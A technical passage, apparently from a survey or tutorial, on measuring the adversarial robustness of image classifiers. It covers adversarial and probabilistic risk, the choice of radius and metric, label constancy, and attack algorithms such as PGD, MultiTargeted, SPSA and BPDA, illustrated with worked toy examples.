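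Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, state the equivalence as

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\sup_{D':\,W_\infty(D,D')\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where only inputs move and labels stay fixed. To see why the right side is at least as large as the left, move every input to its worst neighbour. No input moves further than ε, so the result is an allowed distribution, and its expected risk is the adversarial risk of D. Conversely, in any allowed distribution each input has come from a point at most ε away, so its loss is at most the highest loss in that point's neighbourhood. Averaging over all inputs shows that the right side can't be larger than the left.

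Staib and Jegelka also consider distances that limit the average movement instead of the longest. The opponent is then at least as strong, because it can leave difficult inputs alone and move easy ones further. Take the three test inputs above with ε = 0.4. If each input can move by at most 0.4, only (0.6, 0) becomes an error, and the error rate is 1/3. If only the average movement is limited to 0.4, the opponent can move (0.6, 0) by just over 0.1 and (1, 0) by just over 0.5. The average movement is about 0.2 and the error rate is 2/3. More generally, the p-Wasserstein distance limits the average of the pth power of the movement, which penalises long moves more heavily as p grows. In Staib and Jegelka's experiments on MNIST, as p increased, the movement their algorithm allowed for each image clustered around the overall limit of 0.1, as the theory predicts.

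*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) works out the technical conditions for the equivalence. On a continuous space, each neighbourhood contains uncountably many points, and the highest loss in it may vary so irregularly with x that its average is undefined. Pydi and Jog prove that in ordinary d-dimensional space, the average exists and the equivalence holds if the loss is Lebesgue measurable in x, a mild condition that any continuous loss meets. In their version, the inputs of each class move separately and the class frequencies stay the same. If the loss is also upper semi-continuous, meaning that it never drops suddenly at a single point, a fixed rule that sends each labelled input to one altered input achieves the worst case. The cross-entropy of a ReLU network satisfies both conditions because it is continuous. These difficulties do not arise for 8-bit images, which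 are finite in number. The theorems take the highest loss over every point within ε, including points outside the support of D.

If the inputs a classifier receives in use differ from D only because each has moved by at most ε, its expected risk in use is at most R_ε(f). *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies the same equality to tampered training data. If every training image has moved by at most ε, the original distribution is within ε of the altered one, so the adversarial risk on the altered data is an upper bound on the expected risk on the original data. Training a classifier to have low adversarial risk on the altered data therefore protects its performance on the original data.

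A weaker guarantee remains when some inputs move further. Suppose the average movement is at most μ. By Markov's inequality, at most a share μ/ε of the probability can have moved further than ε. Under the 0–1 loss, that share adds at most μ/ε to the error rate, which gives

$$R'(f)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f)+\frac{\mu}{\varepsilon}$$

for the expected risk R′ on the new distribution. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves a bound of this form. An average movement of one hundredth of ε, for example, adds at most 0.01.

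Neither bound guarantees a low error rate after a large change in how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose new users of the classifier with the isolated cluster send inputs from that cluster 1% of the time. The error rate rises to 0.01, which is 10,000 times the classifier's adversarial risk. The extra probability in the cluster has to come from inputs more than ε away, so the new distribution lies outside the range that R_ε(f) covers. The weaker bound is still correct, but moving the probability that far makes μ/ε about 0.01 or more, so the bound does not guarantee that the error rate will stay near 10⁻⁶.

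### Failures that random noise almost never finds

Some researchers object that a supremum is too strict. It counts a neighbourhood with one misclassified point in a trillion the same as one where half the points are misclassified. In the small network above, the input (1, 0) contributes 0 to the adversarial risk at a radius of 0.49 and 1 at a radius of 0.51, although the errors fill only about 1% of the larger square. At a radius of 0.6, they fill 7.6% of the square.

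In high dimensions, the errors can be far rarer. Suppose an image's margin is the linear score from the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, with 3,072 coordinates, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, and that its value is 0.5. The worst change lowers the margin by 0.96 and causes an error. If each coordinate instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the probability of an error is below 10⁻¹⁷⁹ by Hoeffding's inequality, so adding random noise would never reveal the failure in practice.

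Probabilistic robustness is a measure that takes this rarity into account. For a labelled input (x, y) and a random change δ drawn from a chosen distribution ω within the neighbourhood, it is the probability of a correct prediction:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,y)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\delta)\ \text{predicts}\ y\big].$$

For the input (1, 0) with uniform noise and a radius of 0.6, the probabilistic robustness is 92.4%. Robey and colleagues (2022) added a tolerance ρ and counted an input as robust if its probabilistic robustness is at least 1 − ρ. They also proposed a training method that lowers the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen share of the random changes, taking those with the highest losses. When the share is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average loss, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst case.

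*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. The following results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each colour value by a random amount of up to 0.03. The two middle columns cover only images the network classifies correctly without noise, and the last column covers all test images.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average probabilistic robustness | Share of images with at least 99% | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
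|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 89.82% | 0.0% |
| CVaR on random changes | 89.91% | 98.67% | 92.56% | 0.0% |
| On images altered by PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 46.34% |

The standard network withstood nearly all random noise, but AutoAttack found an error near essentially every test image. Training against an attack improved robustness to both, while training on random changes left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness is mostly a by-product of adversarial training, but that the reverse isn't true.

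That conclusion depends partly on leaving out images that a network misclassifies even without noise. Multiplying the first two columns gives the approximate share of all test images that each network classifies correctly under noise, which is 92.6% for standard training and 83.5% for training against PGD. The standard network does better at this low noise level because it starts with more correct predictions. When the noise reaches 0.08, its probabilistic robustness falls to 76.19%, compared with 97.89% for the PGD-trained network. The PGD-trained network then classifies more of all test images correctly, about 82.1% compared with 72.3%.

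The two measures can also rank networks trained against attacks differently. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) changed this training to give less weight to the altered images with the highest losses. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the change raised probabilistic robustness at their largest noise level from 77.03% with ordinary PGD training to 80.62%, but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. Accuracy on ordinary images was nearly the same, at 82.44% and 82.00%. A developer's choice between the two networks would depend on whether they expect random disturbances or an attacker.

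The case for probabilistic robustness is strong when nobody is trying to cause errors, because the relevant quantity is then how often errors occur. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tested classifiers of microscope images of bowel tissue under disturbances such as blur and changes in brightness. A ResNet-18 with 90.68% accuracy on clean images had a probabilistic robustness of 66.03% when the image was out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. Blur can also change pixels by much more than 8/255, so a low adversarial risk at that radius would be little evidence of robustness to blur.

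The frequency of errors depends on ω, however, and users rarely know the true distribution of disturbances. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore take the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of possible distributions. They prove that the average of this minimum over D lies between robust accuracy and ordinary probabilistic robustness. If the set includes every distribution on the neighbourhood, this average equals robust accuracy. When any change in the neighbourhood causes an error, one of those distributions puts all its probability on that change, so the minimum is zero however little of the neighbourhood the errors fill.

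An attacker can use that distribution. In the linear example, random noise would cause an error less than once in 10¹⁷⁹ attempts, but an attacker who knows the weights can cause one in a single attempt by moving each coordinate by 8/255 against the sign of its weight. This reduces the margin from 0.5 to −0.46.

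## Choosing which nearby inputs count

The attacker's limit of 8/255 is a convention. Adversarial risk depends on the radius ε, the distance metric, and whether neighbourhoods may include inputs outside the support of the data distribution. A poor choice of these can give a perfect classifier a higher adversarial risk than a useless one.

### How far an input can move before its label changes

Giving every neighbour x′ the label of the original input x is correct only under label constancy, which means that the whole neighbourhood has the same true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the limit as the size of the smallest change Δ that turns x into a member of another class:

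$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

Here O is the label people would give, and ⊥ stands for images people can't label. If ε is below ε*(x), no neighbour of x belongs to another class.

Finding ε*(x) requires human judgement, so researchers often measure something easier, the distance between existing images of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Neighbourhoods of radius below r around two such inputs can't overlap, so no image would be assigned two labels. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image in four datasets to the closest training image with a different label. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset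 of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, the usual radius is below half the distance between classes in every row. Yang and colleagues prove that this separation makes zero adversarial risk possible. One classifier that achieves it assigns each image to the class with the closest member. An input of class y starts at distance 0 from class y and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by less than r leaves it less than r from class y and more than r from the others, so the prediction stays correct.

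This classifier needs to know every member of every class, but Yang and colleagues measured only samples, and they acknowledge that classes may be closer together in the full distribution. Even if such a classifier exists, training may not be able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm can always reach 100% test accuracy. But for every learning algorithm, the share of inputs classified correctly throughout their neighbourhoods averages less than 51% across the family.

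Separation also doesn't guarantee label constancy. No two digits of different classes in the MNIST dataset are closer than 0.737, but that doesn't establish that people would still read a 3 as a 3 after a change of 0.36, because the images in between are not in the dataset.

### Changes that alter the true class

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by asking people. Their algorithm, which doesn't use a classifier, starts from an MNIST test digit, say an 8, and searches for a training image of another class that comes close to it after a small rotation, shift, shear or resizing. It then changes the value of each pixel in the 8 by at most ε to bring it closer to that image.

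Tramèr and colleagues, the same five researchers, extended the experiment to a larger radius and added digits that one of them had altered by hand in an image editor. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, 50 of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Largest change per pixel | Success of the algorithm | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
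| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. For the radius of 0.3, the 2019 paper reports a success rate of 21% in its table but 14 images out of 100 in its text, possibly because the higher figure counts every image for which a new label got the most votes. Even 14% shows that label constancy fails at 0.3, which is less than half the distance between MNIST classes. The true share of digits with a class-changing neighbour may be much higher, because failing to find such a neighbour doesn't prove that none exists.

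Class distances also give too large a limit for CIFAR-10. Half the smallest distance between classes is about 27/255, but Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. The usual limit of 8/255 is less than a third of that. For ImageNet, they cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Zoran and colleagues used the same radius for their measurements.

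A classifier that ignores these alterations gets the new class wrong. Tramèr and colleagues compared predictions with the new human labels on the successfully altered digits. At a radius of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of them, while one trained against PGD at 0.3 agreed on 16%. Another network, designed to be robust, had 60% accuracy under attack at 0.4 but agreed with people on only 8%. These percentages come from a few dozen images. The evidence at 0.3 is weaker still, because the ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of about 20 images in the 2020 paper but on none in the 2019 paper.

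A certificate is a proof that the predicted class is constant throughout a neighbourhood. Tramèr and colleagues tested a published classifier proven to keep the correct test label for 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On their 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but the original label is no longer correct for many of the images it covers.

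A classifier can achieve this without getting any better at recognizing digits if it first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. As Jacobsen and colleagues note, most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely affects the rounded image. But if grey strokes turn a 1 into a 4, the altered image can round to the same image as the original, and the classifier must then give both the same label. Test accuracy doesn't suffer, because MNIST contains few digits with such strokes.

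### Why a larger radius does not recover the worst case

Adversarial risk never falls as ε grows, but a large enough radius does not necessarily turn it into worst-case risk. Suppose ε is so large that every neighbourhood is the whole input domain, and the classifier predicts at least two different classes somewhere in it. For any labelled input (x, y), at least one of those predictions differs from y. The opponent can move x to an input with that prediction, which counts as an error because the label stays y. The adversarial risk under the 0–1 loss is therefore 1, even for a perfect classifier, whose worst-case risk is 0.

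A classifier that always predicts the same class does better. With ten equally common classes, it classifies a tenth of the inputs correctly. Moving the inputs doesn't change its prediction, so its adversarial risk is 0.9 at every radius.

The problem starts well before neighbourhoods cover the whole domain. A perfect classifier changes its prediction wherever the true class changes, so its adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which ε*(x) is at most ε. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, people saw a new class in 88% of the hand-altered digits. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would therefore have an adversarial risk of about 0.88 or more. The certified classifier's adversarial risk on the test set is at most 0.13, so a developer who chose between the two by adversarial risk at this radius would reject the perfect classifier.

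### Radii that vary by input

A single radius also applies equally to every input, although some inputs are closer to another class than others. Suppose one input can move by 0.2 before its true class changes and another by 0.6. A common radius has to stay below 0.2, so most of the region where the second input keeps its true class goes unsearched. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and warn that it may be hard to set a consistent radius for all the data.

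Mathematically, ε can be a function of x, and adversarial risk remains a lower bound on worst-case risk under the same conditions as with a single radius. However, it is hard to find a suitable radius for each input without asking people about each one.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, an early language model. It builds a separate neighbourhood for each text from paraphrases of that text, then compares the results with those for fixed radii from 0.01 to 0.5. Using paraphrases gives a reason to expect that points in the neighbourhood keep the text's meaning, but a point between two paraphrases may not correspond to any text. The paper's proofs bound the numerical outputs of a component trained on GPT-2's internal values, so they don't directly give a classifier's adversarial risk.

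*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends estimating the smallest change that makes the classifier fail on each input, then plotting the share of inputs that remain correct as the allowed change grows. This avoids choosing a radius in advance. Under the 0–1 loss, the curve equals one minus the adversarial risk at every radius. Readers can compare classifiers at several radii, but they still have to judge at what radius the original labels stop being valid.

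### What the metric leaves out

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances belong to a family of ℓp distances, in which a larger p gives more weight to the largest changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a rule for converting between them. For inputs with d coordinates, a certificate of radius r_p in the ℓp distance covers every change in the ℓq distance up to

$$r_q=\min\big(d^{\,1/q-1/p},\,1\big)\,r_p,$$

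and some larger changes fall outside it.

Take an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates. The rule gives an ℓ∞ radius of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3{,}072}}\approx 0.009\approx\frac{2.3}{255},$$

less than a third of the usual 8/255. The limit comes from a change spread evenly over the image. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, about a sixteenth of 0.5, because changing one coordinate by slightly more already breaks the ℓ∞ limit. The classifier may still be correct beyond these distances. The rule determines how much of the new neighbourhood the certificate covers, not whether there are errors in the rest.

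Some changes that look small to people are large in both metrics. If a CIFAR-10-sized image has a black left half and a white right half, shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black, so 96 colour values change by 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, which is 32 times the usual limit, and the ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, which is nearly 20 times the limit of 0.5. Cullen and colleagues warn that, for this reason, certificates for ℓp distances are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. Researchers have to measure whether low adversarial risk under one metric helps against such changes.

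Two images can also be a small distance apart and show different objects. Jacobsen and colleagues altered an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball" in two ways. One change, at an ℓ2 distance of 24.3 from the original, was nearly imperceptible. The other, at a distance of 23.2, removed the tennis ball and left a strawberry. Any ℓ2 neighbourhood of the original that includes the first altered image therefore includes the second. The original shows both a tennis ball and a strawberry, so its label was already debatable, but Tramèr and colleagues later gave a clearer example. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird easy to recognise.

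A better metric could reduce these mismatches, but a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a metric always placed an image closer to every member of its own class than to any member of another. Anyone with one labelled example per class could then classify any image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers can't expect such a metric in general.

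### Neighbours outside the support

Uesato and colleagues keep neighbourhoods inside the support, but most research uses the full ball, which contains every input within distance ε. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), for example, requires a correct label for every image within 8/255 of a CIFAR image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that many inputs in such a ball may not be natural data. The full ball is used for practical reasons, because distance is easy to check during an attack but there is no test for whether an input lies in the support. Even the attacks that Uesato and colleagues ran limit only the distance.

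With the full ball, adversarial risk can exceed worst-case risk. Consider images of two pixels, each between 0 and 1. The first pixel is 0 for class A and 1 for class B, the second is always 0, and the classes are equally common. A classifier predicts B when

$$x_1+10\,x_2>0.5.$$

The classifier is correct on both images in the support, so its worst-case risk under the 0–1 loss is 0. An opponent who can use the full ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 can change the class A image from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1). The sum becomes 1, and the classifier wrongly predicts B. It stays correct around the class B image, where the sum is at least 0.9, so the full-ball adversarial risk is 0.5. If neighbourhoods stay inside the support, each contains only its original image, and the adversarial risk is 0.

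The large weight on the second pixel does no harm on data from D, and training on that data gives no reason to reduce it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found evidence that many real adversarial examples exploit weaknesses of this kind. They treat the data as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. In EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, some background pixels are constant, so changing any of them moves the image off the manifold.

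To measure this more generally, Stutz and colleagues created a dataset with a known manifold. Each image was a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, with a random shift, shear, scale and rotation. They attacked classifiers with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. For each adversarial example, they then looked for the closest image that the same font and letter could produce, which was almost always the original test image. The attacks had moved the images nearly at right angles to the manifold, and each adversarial example was about as far from the manifold as from the original image.

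The researchers also searched for errors on the manifold by varying the letter's transformation instead of its individual pixels. They found some, but with more difficulty. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold both fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except for networks trained against attacks.

The results are most reliable for the artificial letters. For real images, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold from 50 similar images or with an image-generating network, and some of their "on-manifold" examples were not realistic. The radius of 0.3 is also large. Still, the pattern suggests that strictly restricting inputs to the support would exclude most of the errors that attacks find, and that the rate of the remaining errors would largely follow test error. Searching the full ball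 finds failures that test error misses, but the measured risk is no longer a lower bound on worst-case risk over the support.

The full ball is the better choice when someone can send altered image files to the classifier, because the classifier will receive those files in use. But if every input comes from D, an error such as the one at (0, 0.1) can never occur.

### Which label counts as correct

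Once a neighbour may have a different true class, researchers have to decide what counts as an adversarial error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions, where h(x) is the predicted class and c(x) the true class:

- Corrupted-instance risk counts an error when h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the original label stays in force. Under the 0–1 loss, the usual adversarial risk is of this type.
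- Prediction-change risk counts an error when h(x′) ≠ h(x), whether or not the original prediction was correct.
- Error-region risk counts an error when h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier has to match the true class of the altered input.

Under label constancy, c(x′) equals c(x), so corrupted-instance risk equals error-region risk. If the classifier is also correct on every original input, all three risks are equal. The risks differ most when neighbourhoods cover the whole domain. The table shows their values in that case for ten equally common classes, assuming that every input in the domain has a true class.

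| Definition | Perfect classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance risk | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prediction-change risk | 1 | 0 |
| Error-region risk | 0 | 1 |

Only error-region risk ranks the classifiers correctly. With neighbourhoods this large, it equals the worst-case risk over the domain under the 0–1 loss, because it is 1 if the classifier makes an error anywhere and 0 otherwise. Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default definition. However, it requires the true class of every altered input, a requirement the usual formula was designed to avoid.

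Their study of simple logical rules shows that the definitions can give different results without such extreme neighbourhoods. An input is a random string of bits, and the true class is 1 if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires 5 bits, while the classifier has learned a rule that requires those 5 and 95 others. The classifier almost always predicts 0. An opponent has to flip every zero among the 100 bits to change its prediction, which takes about 50 flips on average. Causing an error in the error-region sense takes only 2.5 flips on average, because flipping the zeros among the 5 relevant bits makes the true class 1 while the classifier still predicts 0.

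The prediction-change definition therefore makes this classifier look about twenty times as robust as the error-region definition does. The corrupted-instance definition gives an average of about 48.5 flips, so it also misses the weakness. As with the altered MNIST digits, the classifier fails because its prediction stays the same when the true class changes.

### Whether real attackers stay nearby

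Some attackers can use inputs outside even a carefully chosen neighbourhood. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on defences against small input changes study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five types by what they may submit. The first and most restricted receives a random input and may change it only in ways that people can't detect. Small-norm neighbourhoods are meant to represent this attacker. The second may make obvious changes as long as the content survives. The third may submit any input that looks unsuspicious, and the fourth any input that contains a required element, such as working malware. The fifth may submit anything. Only the first two start from an input they didn't choose, so for the other three, distance from an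 original image may have no meaning.

One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises the broadcast. The pirate must preserve the fight but need not hide the alterations, since the viewers want the stream to stay online. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. These changes are far larger than 8/255, so low adversarial risk at that radius is little evidence that the software will recognise the altered streams.

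Before this criticism appeared, Uesato and colleagues had defended local search as a simpler and necessary step towards worst-case guarantees. Jacobsen and colleagues also call robustness to small-norm perturbations a useful benchmark task, despite their own objections. The pirate example partly supports this defence, because someone who can crop a video can also alter its pixels slightly. Software that fails under slight alterations is therefore vulnerable to the pirate too.

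The defence doesn't apply to every attacker. A person who wears a mask in front of a camera can't set individual pixel values, so an error that requires an exact pattern of pixels may be irrelevant to that system. The defence also fails if the radius is so large that the correct label changes within it, because removing the supposed errors then makes the classifier worse. Even where small changes matter, they may not be the most urgent problem. If pirates already crop a company's streams, the company has good reason to deal with cropping first.

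Gilmer and colleagues criticize papers that claim a security benefit, but they exempt research that studies small changes for other reasons. Low adversarial risk at 8/255 is strong evidence for a security claim only if the system's attackers have some reason to keep their changes that small.

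## Searching for the worst nearby input

After choosing a metric and a radius, researchers still have to find the highest loss in each neighbourhood. They use an attack, an algorithm that searches the neighbourhood of x and returns one input from it, written A(x, y). The average loss on the returned inputs is the surrogate adversarial risk:

$$R_{\varepsilon,A}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(A(x,y)),y)\big].$$

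Each returned input belongs to the neighbourhood, so its loss is at most the highest loss there. The same inequality holds after averaging over D:

$$R_{\varepsilon,A}(f)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f).$$

Any attack, however crude, gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk. An attack that returns x unchanged gives the expected risk, and a better one gives a higher value. A tester can run several attacks and keep the worst result for each input, which gives a bound at least as high as the bound from any single attack. Papers usually report accuracy under attack, which is one minus the surrogate risk under the 0–1 loss and therefore an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

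### A bias that more test data cannot remove

The difference between the two risks is the part that the attack missed. Uesato and colleagues call it the classifier's obscurity to the attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(f,A)=R_\varepsilon(f)-R_{\varepsilon,A}(f).$$

A tester who runs the attack on n test inputs and averages the losses gets

$$R_\varepsilon(f)-\text{Obscurity}(f,A)+\text{sampling error}.$$

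The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the obscurity doesn't depend on n, because the attack searches each neighbourhood in the same way however many there are. Ordinary test error has no obscurity term, so more data brings it closer to the expected risk.

Suppose every input has an error in its neighbourhood, so the adversarial risk is 1, but the attack finds the error for only a quarter of the inputs. With 1,000 test images, the estimate is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.014. Using a million images reduces the standard error to 0.0004, but the estimate is still about 0.25, far below the true risk.

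Calculating obscurity exactly requires knowing the adversarial risk, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on obscurity. If attack A finds errors near 25% of the inputs and attack B near 90%, the classifier's obscurity to A is at least 0.65. Uesato and colleagues argue that even before a stronger attack exists, a tester can often judge whether the current attack would detect adversarial examples if there were any. They call a classifier transparent if its obscurity to some efficient attack is low.

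### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks are versions of PGD. The search needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the input, which rules out the 0–1 loss. Uesato and colleagues minimise the margin M, and the attack succeeds once M is negative. In its common form for the ℓ∞ distance, it works as follows:

1. Pick a starting point in the neighbourhood, either x itself or a random point.
2. Keep the network's weights fixed and calculate the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. The gradient has one number per coordinate, which gives the rate at which the margin rises as that coordinate increases.
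3. Move every coordinate by a step size α in the direction that lowers the margin.
4. Project the result back into the neighbourhood. For the ℓ∞ distance, this means that any coordinate more than ε from its original value returns to the limit. If a red value of 100 may change by 8 and a step takes it to 110, it goes back to 108.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the point with the lowest margin.
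6. Restart from another random point, and keep the best result of all the runs.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula, where Π is the projection:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{N_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(k)}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla M\big(x^{(k)},y\big)\Big).$$

The search can also increase the cross-entropy instead of decreasing the margin. The two usually perform about equally well, but the cross-entropy can fail when a network is very confident. In the four-pixel example, the margin for "dog" was 377.15, so the slope of the cross-entropy is around 10⁻¹⁶⁴. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, which would leave the search with no direction to follow. The slope of the margin doesn't depend on confidence in this way.

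The toy network with two ReLU units shows the whole procedure. Its margin for a positive input is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1. At (1, 0) both units are active, so the gradient is (2, 0). Only the first coordinate affects the margin, and the attack lowers it. With ε = 0.6, a step size of 0.2 and a start at x, the search runs like this:

| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 |
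| 1 | (0.8, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0), projected back to (0.4, 0) | −0.2 |

The attack finds an error in three steps. It reaches the lowest margin in this square, which the earlier hand calculation gave as −0.2.

A search from a random start can reach the same margin by a different path. From (1.2, 0.5), four steps lead to (0.4, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1. The second unit is now inactive and the gradient is (1, 1), so the next step lowers both coordinates. The projection then returns the first coordinate to 0.4, so the search is at (0.4, 0.3), where the margin is again −0.2.

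### Why the starting point matters

With more than two classes, the search can move in the wrong direction even on a linear classifier. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with three classes and one input coordinate. For a numerical version of the paper's example, let the original input be x = 0 and let ε = 1. The correct class always scores 0, class 1 scores −1 + 0.9x and class 2 scores −1 − 1.1x.

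A search that starts to the right of 0 has class 1 as the closest competitor, so it moves right and stops at x = 1, where the margin is 0.1 and the prediction is still correct. A search that starts to the left of 0 moves left and reaches an error at x = −1, where the margin is −0.1. One random start finds the error half the time, and two random starts find it with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate search for each wrong class. Each search lowers only the gap between the correct class's score and that wrong class's score. In the example, the search for class 2 moves left from any starting point, so it always succeeds. They prove that MultiTargeted finds the worst input for any linear classifier if the neighbourhood is convex and there is at least one restart per wrong class.

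They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an input had an error in its neighbourhood, PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. This fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes could outscore the correct one in the neighbourhood. In their simulations with more classes, PGD also did worse when fewer wrong classes could outscore the correct one. Good classifiers tend to have few such classes near each input, so this weakness of PGD may matter most when the classifier is good.

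No such proof exists for deep networks, and neither search is always stronger. On a well-known MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues lowered accuracy to 88.36% with MultiTargeted and to 88.21% with carefully tuned ordinary PGD. They found that a popular PGD setting, which takes signed steps of about a tenth of ε on the cross-entropy, was suboptimal for every dataset and network they had tested over the previous year. They advise testers to tune the step size, loss and update rule with a single start, then use the remaining compute for restarts.

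### When the gradient vanishes

Suppose the developer of the toy network adds a defence that rounds both input coordinates to the nearest 0.1 before the first layer. A tiny change to the input now almost never changes the margin, so the gradient is (0, 0). A search that starts at (1, 0) therefore never moves. At ε = 0.6, it returns the original input, with a margin of 1, and the tester records the defence as a success.

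But the point (0.4, 0) is still in the neighbourhood, and rounding leaves it unchanged, so its margin is still −0.2. Over the three test inputs used earlier, (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0), the adversarial risk at this radius is 2/3 with or without rounding. The surrogate risk under this attack has fallen from 2/3 to 0, so the obscurity is 2/3. Researchers call this effect gradient masking.

Random restarts help only if a start lands on an error, since the search can't move from the new starting points either. Errors fill about 3.8% of the square around (1, 0) after rounding, so a few dozen starts would probably find one. With thousands of coordinates, errors can be so rare that random starts are useless.

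Finite differences recover the failure. Instead of calculating a slope at one point, the attack evaluates the margin at two points a short distance apart and divides the difference by the distance. Uesato and colleagues used a version called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which changes all coordinates at once. It draws a random vector v whose entries are 1 or −1 and estimates the gradient as

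$$g=\frac{M(x+\delta v)-M(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v.$$

The general formula divides by each entry of v, which is the same as multiplying when the entries are 1 or −1. The attack averages g over many random vectors before each step.

With δ = 0.1 at the input (1, 0) of the rounded network, v = (1, 1) gives the points (1.1, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1). Their margins are 1.2 and 0.8, so g = (2, 2). For v = (1, −1), the margins are again 1.2 and 0.8, so g = (2, −2). The other two vectors are the opposites of these and give the same estimates. The average of the four estimates is (2, 0), which is the gradient of the network without rounding. Three signed steps of 0.2 then reach (0.4, 0), as before. But δ has to be large enough. With δ = 0.01, both points round to (1, 0), so the difference between their margins is 0 and the search is stuck again.

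An attacker who knows about the rounding can use a method that takes less computation, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker rounds as usual when calculating the margin but ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient. This also gives (2, 0) at the starting point.

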